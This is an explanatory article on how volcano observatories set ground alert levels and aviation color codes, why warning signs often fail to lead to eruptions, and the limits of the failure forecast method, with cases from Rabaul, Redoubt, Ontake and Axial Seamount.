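# Volcano alert levels as staged warnings under uncertain signs

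## What does a volcanic alert level tell people?

A volcanic alert level is a step on a short, ranked official scale of how restless or dangerous a volcano is. In most countries, a volcano observatory sets the level, monitors the volcano and reports on it to officials, the public and airlines. There are more than 80 such observatories around the world. They label the steps with words, numbers or colors, and raise the level as a volcano grows more restless and lower it as activity dies down. They have to choose a level before anyone knows whether the restlessness will lead to an eruption, and often it does not.

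### Magma, steam and the signs observatories measure

Magma is molten rock underground that contains dissolved gas. It is usually lighter than the rock around it, so it tends to rise, often pausing in a chamber a few kilometers down. As it nears the surface, the pressure on it falls and the gas bubbles out. Gas escapes from runny magma, which flows out as lava, but stiff magma traps the gas and may blow apart into ash. Volcanologists call it a magmatic eruption when fresh magma reaches the surface and a failed eruption when the magma stops underground.

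A phreatic eruption is a steam explosion. Heat from below turns groundwater to steam, which bursts out and throws old rock, but no fresh magma, into the air. New magma does not have to rise to the surface first, so there is often little or no warning.

Rising magma usually disturbs its surroundings in ways instruments can detect. Takagi and Yamasato's *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* describes the usual sequence at Asamayama, one of Japan's most active volcanoes. Magma first refills a chamber about 5 kilometers west of the volcano. The chamber swells and slightly raises the ground above it. Rock breaks around the chamber and along the conduit to the crater, causing earthquakes. The magma gives off gas, so more sulfur dioxide comes out of the crater. As magma and gas rise, seismometers record other kinds of shaking, including tremor, a continuous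 vibration. Finally, the crater floor may grow hot enough to glow at night.

Most monitoring follows these effects. *Global monitoring capacity*, a survey of the institutions that watch volcanoes, grades each volcano's monitoring by three of them: earthquakes, ground deformation and gas. *The global volcano monitoring infrastructure database (GVMID)* describes how satellites, gas spectrometers and microphones for very low-frequency sound now supplement the instruments on the ground. According to Discover's *Indonesian Eruption Update for February 11, 2014* (2014), Indonesian volcanologists had Kelut, a volcano in East Java, at the second-highest alert level that month because shallow earthquakes had increased, the volcano was swelling and the water in its crater was warming.

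A single reading means little without a comparison to the volcano's past activity. Gas, for instance, can seep from vents and soil continuously between eruptions (IFRC, 2021). Volcanologists therefore use "unrest" only for activity above a volcano's normal background. A precursor is a sign that comes before an eruption, but the same sign can also appear when no eruption follows.

### The four American terms

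All U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) volcano observatories have used the same four-term alert scale since 2006. Three of the terms come from the National Weather Service. Cynthia Gardner and Marianne Guffanti define the terms in the fact sheet *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006). Each of the lower three has one meaning when a volcano is becoming more active and another when its activity is declining.

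| Term | Meaning when activity is rising or steady | Meaning after a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background state, no eruption | Activity has ceased and the volcano is back at background |
| Advisory | At least one measurement lies outside the background range; an eruption is by no means certain | Unrest has fallen a good deal but is still above background |
| Watch | Unrest is strong or growing and an eruption is more likely, at an uncertain time; or an eruption with limited hazards is under way | A renewed hazardous eruption is quite possible; or the eruption has settled into a style with limited hazards |
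| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | (highest level) |

A volcano at Normal may steam, shake and swell, as long as it stays within the range that scientists expect from its own history or that of similar volcanoes. Scientists also revise that range, so unrest that first looked anomalous may later count as background. If a quiet volcano has no ground instruments, they call it "unassigned" rather than Normal, because they cannot confirm that it is quiet. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* explains that if satellites, distant seismometers or eyewitnesses detect activity at such a volcano, scientists give it a level and afterwards return it to unassigned without passing through Normal. Gaps in monitoring are common. When USGS introduced the scale, it counted about 80 American volcanoes that had erupted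 in the previous 500 years and had monitoring on about 50 of them.

Watch is the most awkward of the four terms because it covers two different situations: either unrest is strong or growing but nothing has erupted yet, or an eruption has begun but threatens few people. The fact sheet's example of the second is Mount St. Helens in 2006, where lava was piling up quietly into a dome, far from any town. People who hear only the word "Watch" can't tell whether the volcano is erupting. In both situations, the danger to people on the ground is limited for now but could grow, because unrest may lead to an eruption and a mild eruption can change quickly. The level becomes Warning once scientists believe that a highly hazardous eruption is imminent, even if nothing has erupted yet. Warning applies both to a huge explosive eruption and to a lava flow heading towards houses. A separate four-color aviation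 code accompanies the terms because danger to aircraft can differ from danger on the ground.

### Describing, forecasting and instructing

An alert level can be a description of what the volcano is doing now, a forecast of what it may do next, or an instruction to people on how to respond. Many scales mix these, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

The American scale mostly describes what a volcano is doing now. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, group it with New Zealand's because in both countries scientists set the level by the volcano's current activity and attach no advice on what to do. The American scale also includes the forecasts "increased potential of eruption" and "imminent", but these are vague and give no probability or date. USGS says the terms alone do not give communities enough information to choose a course of action, so every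 change of level comes with a text on the nature of the unrest and the likely hazards.

Only a minority of alert-level scales give instructions. The International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI) keeps a global database of alert-level systems, *VALID*, which covers 92 systems from 32 countries and 45 issuing agencies. About 29 percent of the systems, or roughly 27, link levels to evacuations, closures or limits on land use. The share of countries or volcanoes may differ, because one country can run several systems and one system can cover dozens of volcanoes. Some countries tie each level to zones on a printed hazard map, so that residents can look up what a level means for their street. Others publish an evacuation map only when the level is high enough to require one.

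Japan has the most developed scale of the instructing kind. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which also forecasts the weather, runs five levels at 49 volcanoes. Each of the upper four has a keyword that is itself an instruction, and the Japan National Tourism Organization's *Volcanic Warning / Eruption Alert* page gives them to visitors in English:

- Level 2: do not approach the crater.
- Level 3: do not approach the volcano.
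- Level 4: evacuation of the elderly and others who need more time.
- Level 5: evacuate.

Level 1 carries no such order and means only that activity could increase. Every level also has a target area, where lives are at risk. This area depends on where people live and on the size of the expected eruption, so explosions of the same size could call for different levels at two volcanoes.

In practice, the scale mainly keeps hikers and tourists away from craters, and most alerts do not affect towns. Between December 2007 and February 2025, by Takagi and Yamasato's count, the agency issued Level 2 alerts 95 times and Level 3 alerts 37 times, but Levels 4 and 5 only twice each. The instructions can be quite exact even when the science behind them is unsettled, as at Mount Aso, on the island of Kyushu. On June 21, 2026, the agency raised the volcano from Level 1 to Level 2, which closed the area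 around the craters. In August the agency raised it to Level 3, and an official warned of large flying rocks and pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot ash and gas) within about 2 kilometers of one crater. The official added that the agency could not say, on a scientific basis, how the activity related to a powerful earthquake on July 28, according to Jiji Press' *Volcanic Alert for Mount Aso in Kumamoto Raised to Level 3* (2026).

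Japan can attach instructions to alert levels because local councils plan the response beforehand. For each volcano, a council of officials, forecasters and volcanologists agrees on eruption scenarios, hazard maps, evacuation areas and when to issue evacuation notices. Hayato Komatsu of the meteorological agency writes in *Volcanic observation and warnings in JMA* that this design is uncommon elsewhere and lets local governments react quickly even to a sudden eruption.

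Researchers disagree about whether other countries should copy Japan in fixing recommended actions in advance. Fearnley and Beaven draw on 93 interviews, conducted between 2007 and 2009, with scientists at the five American observatories and the people who rely on them. They found that a level was useful for getting attention, but that officials understood a situation and decided how to respond through phone calls, meetings and other exchanges in which they could ask questions. American observatories therefore phone key agencies in a set order as soon as they change a level, and send the written notice afterwards. Takagi and Yamasato reply that Japan's fixed actions have largely solved this problem, but they base that claim on the system's design, not on interviews with its users. The claim seems plausible for eruptions that a council has planned for, but less so for others.

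The American approach also has a weakness, because it doesn't fully separate science from policy as intended. Scientists are supposed to describe the volcano, while officials with legal authority decide whether to close a road. But Fearnley's earlier research found that scientists consult locally and weigh social and political factors when they choose a level. They know that hotels may lose their guests even when a level doesn't formally trigger any action.

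This variety makes levels hard to compare across countries. In Japan, Level 2 already signals a possible eruption, and everything quieter falls under Level 1. At three Philippine volcanoes, scientists may raise the level from 0 to 1 for unrest that they do not connect with any imminent eruption. Mexico has used seven levels for emergency managers at Popocatépetl but shows the public only three colors. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories has no common standard for hazards on the ground. Its *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* explains that volcanoes behave differently, monitoring is uneven, and populations differ in language and in what colors mean to them.

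### Where the scales came from

Organized volcano monitoring is older than alert levels. *Volcano hazard mitigation program in Indonesia* recounts that Kelut erupted through its crater lake in 1919 and killed 5,011 people, many of them in volcanic mudflows, and that the government founded a permanent volcanological survey soon afterwards. Formal alert levels came some sixty years later. Scientists at Mount St. Helens accurately warned of 19 out of 21 explosions between 1980 and 1986, up to three weeks ahead, which made many of them more confident about prediction. In 1983 planners at Rabaul, a town inside a large volcanic crater in Papua New Guinea, wrote a four-stage forecasting scale into their disaster plan. Each stage stood for a time window: years to months, months to weeks, weeks to days, and days to hours. *Eruption expected*, an NZPA-AAP news agency report, says that by September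 1984 the authorities had declared "stage three or orange" at Ulawun, another volcano on the same island. A United Nations handbook recommended stages of alert to other countries in 1985. The idea spread quickly after 1990, helped by the five-level scale that scientists drew up for Mount Pinatubo in 1991. Countries then began to standardize their systems. The United States replaced its observatories' local scales in 2006, Japan introduced its present system in 2007, and New Zealand merged two scales into one in 2014.

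### False alarms and missed eruptions

Rabaul was also an early example of how a scale can go wrong. On October 29, 1983, after swarms of earthquakes, officials declared Stage 2, which meant they expected an eruption within weeks to months. The unrest grew, and in April 1984 instruments recorded more than 13,000 earthquakes. By then, part of the harbor shore had risen about 1.6 meters since 1973. Businesses and families left, including perhaps 40 percent of the people in the most exposed areas south of the town center. The unrest then faded without an eruption.

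This was a false alarm, meaning a raised level or an evacuation that is not followed by the feared eruption. The term does not imply that the decision was wrong. With the ground rising and thousands of earthquakes a month, a higher stage was a reasonable response. How badly a false alarm reflects on a scale depends partly on how the level is defined. The definition of an American Advisory allows for the possibility that no eruption follows. Rabaul's Stage 2 specified a period in which an eruption was expected, and that period passed without one.

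The opposite error is a missed eruption, which begins before the level is raised. Ontake, a mountain in central Japan popular with hikers, had a phreatic (steam-driven) eruption in September 2014 that killed 63 people. The signs beforehand had been weaker than those before its previous eruption, in 2007, and the agency had not raised the level.

The alert levels only partly worked in Rabaul's next crisis. Johnson's *Fire Mountains of the Islands* reports that officials declared Stage 2 at 6:15 on the evening of September 18, 1994. Overnight the observatory's scientists became convinced that an eruption was coming and recommended Stage 3, but officials put off the decision until daybreak because people were already leaving on their own. Early the next morning, provincial radio was still repeating the Stage 2 message and advising that nobody needed to evacuate. The first volcano erupted at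 6:06 and a second at 7:17, and officials declared Stages 3 and 4 too late to help anyone. Formally this was not a missed eruption, because officials had raised the level about twelve hours earlier, but Stage 2 still indicated an eruption weeks or months away. Only five people died, four from the ashfall and one from lightning, more because residents had decided to leave on their own than because of the alert scale.

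Observatories cannot eliminate both missed eruptions and false alarms with the signs they have. Raising the level on weaker evidence means fewer missed eruptions but more false alarms, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. According to the handbook chapter *Developing a Volcano Emergency Plan* (UNDRO and UNESCO, 1985), the choice of stage often depends less on an objective estimate of the probability of a violent eruption than on how many false alarms the authorities and the public will tolerate before they lose confidence.

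## Why do aircraft have their own volcano color codes?

Volcanic ash can stop a jet engine hundreds of kilometers from the volcano, over towns that the eruption does not threaten. A pilot may pass dozens of volcanoes in one night and mainly needs to know whether any of them is emitting ash or may soon. An alert level written for people who live near a crater is of little use for this. Volcano observatories therefore use a separate scale for airlines and air traffic controllers, the aviation color code, which runs from green through yellow and orange to red.

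### What ash does to a jet engine

Volcanic ash consists of tiny, hard fragments of solidified magma, unlike the soft ash of a wood fire. When a jet engine sucks them in, the heat inside melts them, and the melt sticks to the turbine blades. As the coating builds up, it disturbs the flow of gas until the engine stalls. The ash also pits the windshield, sometimes so badly that the crew can hardly see out. Dry ash doesn't show up on weather radar.

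In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines in ash from Galunggung, an Indonesian volcano. After that and other bad encounters with ash, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, in 1987 set up a worldwide system for reporting eruptions and ash clouds. The color code grew out of a near-disaster in Alaska in 1989 (Guffanti and Miller, 2013, *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation*).

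### The Redoubt encounter

Redoubt, a volcano 180 kilometers southwest of Anchorage, began erupting on December 14, 1989, after 21 quiet years. The next day an explosion sent ash at least 12 kilometers into the air. Ninety minutes later KLM Flight 867 from Amsterdam was descending towards Anchorage with 231 passengers and 14 crew. *Dust in the Wind* (Brotak, 2017) recounts that the plane entered a cloud that looked dark but harmless at about 25,000 feet. It was then 280 kilometers from the volcano. Scientists had faxed a warning, but according to the Juneau Empire's *Redoubt’s big impact 30 years ago*, the pilots had not seen it.

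The crew increased thrust, which made the problem worse because an engine at high power runs hotter and melts more ash. About a minute and a half after the plane entered the cloud, all four engines lost power. The plane fell more than 3.5 kilometers towards mountainous terrain before the crew could restart them. *Case Study KLM 867* (Albright, 2012) explains that the ash on the turbine blades cooled and broke off as the plane descended, and that the crew would have done better to reduce thrust. No passenger was hurt. The damage was about $80 million, which Smithsonian Magazine's *How Active Volcanoes Can Put Airplanes in Danger* (2025) compares to the price of a new 747 at the time.

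The airlines serving Anchorage suspended their flights, as Edward Haeseker of Alaska Airlines recalled in *Alaska Airlines Operating Procedures During the 1989-1990 Redoubt Eruptions*. On December 17, two more jets flew into the ash cloud over west Texas. By then, the Alaska Volcano Observatory notes, the ash was up to 55 hours old and had traveled 5,300 kilometers. *The 1989-1990 eruption of Redoubt Volcano, Alaska* (1994) reports that ash from Redoubt damaged a total of five commercial jetliners between December and February.

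The observatory's scientists had known that Redoubt was erupting but had lacked a quick way to tell people who were not volcanologists. They devised the color code during the eruption and began using it on February 8, 1990. They deliberately left out volcanological detail that a pilot or dispatcher could not use. At first, orange meant a small ash eruption and red a large one. The dividing line was a plume height of 25,000 feet, because most flights over the North Pacific cruise above that.

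The first test came in 1992, when Mount Spurr, another Alaskan volcano, exploded three times. Its ash disrupted flights in the eastern United States for a day but damaged no aircraft. The code was only part of the reason, since the observatory, the weather service and the airlines had also improved their coordination after Redoubt. Russian scientists adopted the code for the volcanoes of Kamchatka in 1993, and ICAO endorsed it for worldwide use in 1997.

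### What the four colors mean

Apart from minor wording changes, the current definitions date from 2004. They appear in ICAO's *Handbook on the International Airways Volcano Watch (IAVW)* (2026), last revised in March 2026.

| Color | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The volcano is in its normal, non-eruptive state, or has returned to it |
| Yellow | Unrest is elevated above known background levels; or activity has fallen significantly from a higher level, but scientists are watching for a renewed increase |
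| Orange | Unrest is heightened and an eruption is more likely; or an eruption is under way with no or minor ash emission |
| Red | An eruption with significant ash emission is forecast to be imminent, or is under way |

ICAO has also added "unassigned", with the same meaning as on the American ground scale.

ICAO's experts dropped the 25,000-foot line because ash is dangerous at any altitude. They let orange, like Watch, cover both strong unrest and a minor eruption, which makes sense for aviation because dispatchers do little in either case beyond watching the volcano closely. By 1997, the Alaskan scientists had tied yellow to an eruption within weeks, orange to one within a few days and red to one within 24 hours. Rabaul's stages had used similar time windows. ICAO rejected the Alaskan windows because it doubted that any set would fit volcanoes all over the world.

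### One notice, from the observatory to the cockpit

Observatories announce a color in a short, standardized message called the Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA). Acethorp and Schneider's *Evolution of the Volcano Observatory Notice to Aviation (VONA)* (2025) gives an example from Shishaldin, a volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The eruption began at 13:50 Universal Time on October 3, 2023, and the notice is timed at 14:12. It raises the color from orange to red, gives the height of the ash cloud's top as 40,000 feet based on satellite images, and lists the cloud's direction as south.

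ICAO's procedures for such a notice run as follows:

1. Scientists at the observatory phone the area control center, whose controllers direct aircraft in that airspace. They also phone the meteorological watch office, which issues weather warnings for aviation, and the Volcanic Ash Advisory Center, one of nine in the world that track ash clouds. Only then do they send the written notice.
2. Controllers immediately tell the pilots of any aircraft that the ash could affect, alert neighboring control centers and open routes around the danger. A national office publishes a notice for crews and dispatchers who are still planning their flights.
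3. Forecasters at the ash center look for the cloud in satellite images and use a computer model to work out where the wind will carry it. They issue an advisory with the present and forecast position of the ash, and update it at least every six hours.
4. The meteorological watch office uses the advisory to write a warning for the airspace it covers and sends this to the controllers. Pilots who see or enter ash report it by radio, and the ash center's forecasters use those reports in turn.

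Ash is most dangerous to jets in the first few hours after an eruption, so ICAO tells controllers to send their first notice without waiting for details. That notice may state only that someone has reported an eruption or an ash cloud, with the time and place.

The color describes only the volcano, so scientists may lower it once an eruption stops, while the ash cloud is still crossing air routes. Even if the code had existed in 1989, the pilots over Texas could not have located the ash from the color of a volcano in Alaska. Crews depend on the ash centers for that information. In November 2025 the centers in London and Toulouse began issuing more detailed forecasts, which give the ash concentration in layers 5,000 feet deep, at three-hour steps up to a day ahead. ICAO has recommended that all nine centers issue them from November 2026.

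### When the ground and the air need different levels

The color code came before the American ground terms. It inspired them, according to a Big Island Video News article by Natalia Deligne of the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory. When the Alaskan scientists adopted the ground terms, they announced in *New alert system for volcanic activity* that the colors would from then on reflect only the hazard to aviation.

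The ground alert level and the aviation color code usually move together, with Watch paired with orange and Warning with red. But USGS pairs Watch with red when an eruption's ash drifts into air routes but doesn't fall heavily on towns, and Warning with orange when a major eruption produces little or no ash, such as one that produces only large lava flows.

The ash over west Texas on December 17, 1989, before either scale existed, endangered aircraft but not the towns beneath them. Iceland had the opposite problem in 2021. Lava began to flow at Fagradalsfjall, near the country's main airport, on March 19. Within half a day scientists confirmed there was no ash and lowered the aviation color code from red to orange, where it stayed until October. Meanwhile the authorities had to deal with lava, gas pollution and grass fires. Iceland had no separate ground scale for volcanoes, and its scientists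 concluded that the aviation code alone was not enough.

When earthquakes shook the island of São Jorge in the Azores in 2022, scientists used separate scales for the ground and for aviation. On March 23 they raised the ground alert level to V4, meaning a threat of eruption, and the aviation code to yellow. On June 9 they lowered the ground level to V3, still well above normal, and returned the aviation code to green. Residents still had reason for concern, but ash was unlikely in the near future. The observatory reported no confusion, perhaps because the ground level went to civil protection officials and the aviation code to the ash centers.

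### How European observatories use the code

A red aviation code does not mean the same thing everywhere. Barsotti, Scollo and colleagues (2024) found this in *The European Volcano Observatories and their use of the aviation colour code*, which compares 13 institutions that monitor volcanoes in Europe and its overseas territories.

Icelandic scientists raised the color code to red as soon as the 2021 eruption began, then lowered it 11 hours later, after a surveillance flight and other observations had ruled out ash. On La Palma that September, Spanish scientists started at orange because there was little ash, and went to red four days later, when an ash column had risen to 5,000 meters. The eruption without ash therefore started at a higher color than the one with some. At Etna, in Sicily, scientists use red mainly when strong ash emission spreads beyond a no-fly circle with a radius of one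 nautical mile around the summit. At Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of Réunion, scientists issued notices for 20 eruptions between 2015 and 2022 and never needed red.

Observatories also differ in how they lower the color code after an eruption. On Réunion, scientists declare the eruption over and return to green as soon as the volcanic tremor stops. At Etna, they wait until someone has directly observed the end, because instrument readings can be misleading during a pause. Observatories depart furthest from the official definitions during long unrest. La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, has been at yellow on the local ground scale for decades, but its aviation color has remained green, even though a literal reading of ICAO's definition would make it yellow. The observatory considers a yellow that lasts for decades useless to pilots, and it is probably right.

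Barsotti and colleagues asked ICAO when to go to red, when to return to green, how to treat long unrest, and how often to repeat a notice when an eruption poses no danger to aircraft. New rules that took effect in late November 2025 settle only the last question. Observatories should now issue a notice at least once a day at red, once a week at orange and twice a month at yellow. The notice became a "recommended practice", with a fixed template and a version that computers can read, according to ICAO's *Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA)* (2026). American observatories switched to the new format in March 2026, according to USGS (2026), and still write plain-language notices for the public.

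ICAO did not define "significant" ash or "significant" unrest, and it tells observatories to develop their own criteria from each volcano's history. An observatory may even send a notice without a color. Just after the rules changed, *WOVO-VAAH program* (Barsotti, 2025) presented a survey in which only half of the observatories that issued notices used the color code in them.

### One world standard or many local scales?

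A worldwide standard makes the most sense for aviation. Acethorp and Schneider give the example of a flight from Auckland to Vancouver, whose planners have to consider volcanoes all along the route. They can't learn a different scale for each country, and their software can read the notices only if every observatory follows the same template. Users of the code also have much the same job everywhere, which is to keep aircraft out of ash. People on the ground usually deal with only one volcano, so a world scale would benefit them little and would fit their local hazards and evacuation plans less well than a local one.

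It is less clear whether observatories should also share one threshold for red. Uniform colors would be easier for dispatchers to compare, and going to red at the start of every eruption would protect aircraft in the hours when ash is most dangerous. This can cause little disruption if scientists can quickly check for ash. Iceland's precautionary red lasted 11 hours in 2021 and an hour and a half at the next eruption, in August 2022. On Réunion, though, the same rule would have produced 20 unnecessary reds in seven years, and airlines might have learned to ignore them. An observatory with that much experience has good reason to set its own threshold, but one whose volcano has not erupted in modern times would do better to start at red and lower the color once it has ruled out ash.

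## Why do the same warning signs sometimes lead to an eruption and sometimes to nothing?

Scientists have no instrument that shows exactly where magma is, so they infer its position from cracking rock, escaping gas and swelling ground. Each of these signs can have another cause. Even when magma is rising, it usually stops before it reaches the surface, so unrest can end without an eruption in either case.

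### What else can produce each signal

Observatories report earthquakes from breaking rock more often than any other sign of unrest. Rising magma cracks the rock around it, but volcanoes also sit on ordinary faults, which can slip without any magma moving. Seismic waves from a large earthquake elsewhere can also set off a swarm of earthquakes at a volcano. According to *A review framework of how earthquakes trigger volcanic eruptions*, these large earthquakes trigger unrest more often than they trigger magmatic eruptions, and the unrest most commonly takes the form of more earthquakes. Japanese officials faced this uncertainty about the cause of earthquakes at Mount Aso in August 2026.

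Low-frequency earthquakes shake the ground more slowly and, like tremor, usually point to fluid moving through cracks. *Failed magmatic eruptions* (Moran, Newhall and Roman, 2011) lists swarms of low-frequency earthquakes and tremor among the best signs of a coming eruption, because they suggest that gas pressure in the magma is rising. Yet Shishaldin, in Alaska, had such swarms from 2001 to 2004 without an eruption. These signals can increase when magma loses its gas and stiffens, which makes the magma more likely to stall. Hot groundwater can also produce tremor.

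Sulfur dioxide is a more specific sign of magma, because it comes from fresh, gas-rich magma at shallow depth. But groundwater absorbs it, so little of the gas can escape even when magma is close to the surface. Once heat has dried out a path through the wet rock, the gas gets through and the readings jump, even if the magma has not risen further. Readings can also drop shortly before an eruption, as they did at Pinatubo in 1991. Moran and colleagues reject volcanologists' earlier practice of taking a lack of sulfur dioxide as evidence that magma would not erupt.

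Swelling ground suggests that magma is collecting below, but hot water and gas under pressure can also lift the surface. Sometimes the instruments show swelling when the volcano has not swollen at all. After storms in 2026, groundwater shifted the soil around the instruments that measure tilt at Kīlauea, in Hawaii. Big Island Now's *Hawai'i Volcano Blog* explains that this made the timing of the next lava fountains harder to forecast.

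At a poorly monitored volcano, scientists may not know whether an eruption has begun. In July 2026, satellite images showed plumes of discolored water over Ahyi Seamount, a submarine volcano in the Northern Mariana Islands. USGS (2026) said the cause could be hot gas escaping into the sea or lava erupting on the seabed, and raised the alert level to Advisory because either would mean more unrest.

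### How rising magma comes to a stop

Moran and colleagues call it a failed eruption when magma rises to within about 2 to 3 kilometers of the surface, causes abnormal earthquakes, swelling or gas, and then stops. The eruption still counts as failed if there are steam explosions but no magma comes out. Magma that stops much deeper, as it did about 8 kilometers below the Three Sisters volcanoes in Oregon, does not count.

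Whether magma erupts depends largely on how fast it rises compared with how fast it loses gas. Expanding gas bubbles drive magma upward. If it rises quickly, it keeps most of its gas, the bubbles grow as the pressure falls, and the magma speeds up further. If it rises slowly, the gas leaks out. Crystals then form and stiffen the magma, which slows it down and gives the gas more time to leak. Two batches of magma could start out similar and cause similar earthquakes before one accelerates toward an eruption and the other stalls.

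Whether magma erupts also depends on its surroundings. It may stall if the supply from below dwindles, or if it meets a layer of rock it cannot get through and spreads sideways. A steam explosion or a landslide can help it erupt by suddenly taking weight off the magma, which lets more gas bubble out.

In 1996 Akutan, a volcano in the Aleutian Islands, swelled and had earthquake swarms, and cracks opened on its northwest flank. Then the activity stopped without an eruption. Swarms and steam explosions far outnumber magmatic eruptions, so Moran and colleagues believe that most magma intrusions stop underground. This inference is rough, since some of those swarms probably had nothing to do with magma.

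Signs that magma is rising quickly are among the most useful for judging whether unrest will lead to an eruption. If earthquakes and swelling accelerate, the magma has less time to lose its gas. Fresh volcanic glass in the ash of a steam explosion is another strong sign, because it shows that new magma was involved. Neither sign is conclusive, and rapidly growing earthquake swarms have also preceded failed eruptions.

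### How often unrest ends in an eruption

In the best-known count, 47 percent of reported volcanic unrest ended in an eruption. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) used Smithsonian Institution reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. It defined unrest as a departure from a volcano's background behavior that causes concern because an eruption might follow within hours to a few months. Unrest counted as pre-eruptive if it ended in lava or an explosion that threw out fragments, and as non-eruptive if it faded or if no eruption had come by the end of July 2011. As worded, the definition of pre-eruptive unrest includes steam explosions, which Moran and colleagues would class as failed eruptions.

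The 47 percent seems to be based on fewer than 228 volcanoes. It matches 61 of the 131 volcanoes on land for which Phillipson and colleagues could work out how long the unrest had lasted. In a different table, they class 135 of 198 volcanoes with a known gap since the previous eruption, or 68 percent, as pre-eruptive. The most likely explanation for the difference is that no one recorded when the unrest began at many of the volcanoes that erupted, so the smaller sample leaves them out.

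Even the larger figure may overstate how often unrest in general leads to an eruption, because scientists lose interest when unrest fades and observatories may never report it. The cut-off date has the opposite effect, since some volcanoes counted as non-eruptive may have erupted later, but this probably matters less. Better instruments also detect more faint unrest, which would gradually lower the share that ends in eruption even if volcanoes' behavior did not change.

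How often unrest leads to an eruption differs by type of volcano. Of the volcanoes with known durations, 7 of 9 shield volcanoes erupted, compared with 44 of 93 stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones. Shield volcanoes are broad and gently sloping, and a plentiful supply of magma keeps a hot path open in them. The results were similar in a more recent satellite comparison of ground movement. *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 540 volcanoes in which nearly half of those whose ground swelled or sank did not erupt.

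There may also be little time to decide. In the same data, half of the stratovolcanoes that erupted did so within 35 days of the first reported unrest. Phillipson and colleagues expected that warning times might be longer after a long dormancy, but found no good evidence of this.

### When a restless volcano goes quiet

If earthquakes, swelling and gas all decline over weeks or months, the magma has probably lost the force that was pushing it upward. A drop over hours or days is much harder to interpret. Magma may have come so close to the surface that it no longer needs to break rock. Groundwater may have chilled the tip of the magma into a hard crust that holds back the magma and gas while pressure builds underneath. Gas readings can also fall because water has flooded a dry vent. In the first hours, scientists often cannot tell whether the volcano is calming down or about to erupt.

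Phreatic eruptions can give even less notice. The hot water that drives them is often trapped near the surface under rock sealed by minerals, and pressure builds until the seal fails. At Whakaari, a New Zealand island volcano that erupted in 2019, earthquake activity fell a week beforehand and the seal first failed only 17.5 hours before the explosion, according to *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*. Ontake's earthquakes changed slightly two to three months before it erupted in 2014. Such small changes are easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time they look much like the volcano's normal variation.

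### Extending a line to the eruption date

Before some eruptions, earthquakes or swelling speed up in a regular way, much as a rock sample under a heavy load cracks faster and faster until it breaks. Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, used this to estimate when an eruption would begin. Volcanologists call his approach the failure forecast method. It assumes that the growth of a signal depends on how fast the signal is already coming in:

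dR/dt = K × R^α

R is the rate of the signal, such as earthquakes per day, K is a constant, and α usually lies between 1 and 2. When α is 2, the inverse of the rate, 1/R, falls by K every day, so a plot of 1/R against time is a straight line sloping down. The rate would be infinite where the line reaches zero. That is physically impossible, so forecasters take this point as the time when the rock gives way and the eruption starts.

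Suppose an observatory counts these earthquakes (the numbers are invented):

| Day | Earthquakes per day | Inverse of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.05 |

The inverse falls by 0.01 a day. On day 15 it has 0.05 left to fall, which takes five more days, so the forecast is day 20.

This works only because the numbers are neat. Earthquakes come irregularly, and a volcano that averages 20 a day can easily have 16 or 24 on a given day. If there are 24 on day 15, a line through the last two points reaches zero between days 18 and 19. If there are 16, it reaches zero after day 23, so chance alone can move the date by almost five days.

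The pace may also change. If the inverse of the daily earthquake count falls only half as fast after day 15, it reaches zero on day 25 instead of day 20. On day 20, the observatory would be counting 40 earthquakes a day with no eruption. Or the magma may stall, in which case the count stays at 20 a day and the inverse stays at 0.05, never reaching zero. But a forecaster who fits one straight line to all four readings on day 20 would still predict an eruption near day 24, even though one may never happen.

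In 1991 Voight and Cornelius, in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed how the method might have predicted two episodes of dome growth at Mount St. Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt, all events whose dates they already knew. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, wrote that nobody had formally evaluated the method's performance. They simulated 200 accelerating signals with a little random noise, all ending on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the standard method gave too early a date in every simulation.

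The main problem is that taking the inverse of the rate exaggerates random errors, especially early on, when the rate is low. This tends to raise the early end of the line and make it too steep. Bell and colleagues got better results by fitting a curve directly to the original rates, with a statistical model suited to the noise in them. But before Etna's eruption in September 1989, both methods would have given too early a date, and the standard one often gave a date that had already passed.

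A change of pace has also upset forecasts at Axial Seamount, a submarine volcano about 500 kilometers off Oregon. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists anticipated its 2015 eruption about seven months ahead from the pattern of seafloor swelling. In July 2024, William Chadwick of Oregon State University projected when the swelling would return to its level before that eruption, and forecast a new eruption by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Underwater volcano off Oregon coast likely won't erupt until mid-to-late 2026* reports that the swelling had slowed again by April 2025, which pushed the date back. In his slides, Chadwick (2026) conceded that he was "moving the goal posts again".

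Lei and colleagues are now testing a more elaborate failure model at Axial, in its first test before an eruption rather than after one. They began in November 2025 and planned to make a forecast about once a month. They keep each forecast secret but publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so anyone can later check that they did not alter it. After the next eruption they will release all the forecasts, including the wrong ones. If the data do not fit an acceleration towards failure, the model gives no date, which should avoid the mistake on day 20 of the invented example.

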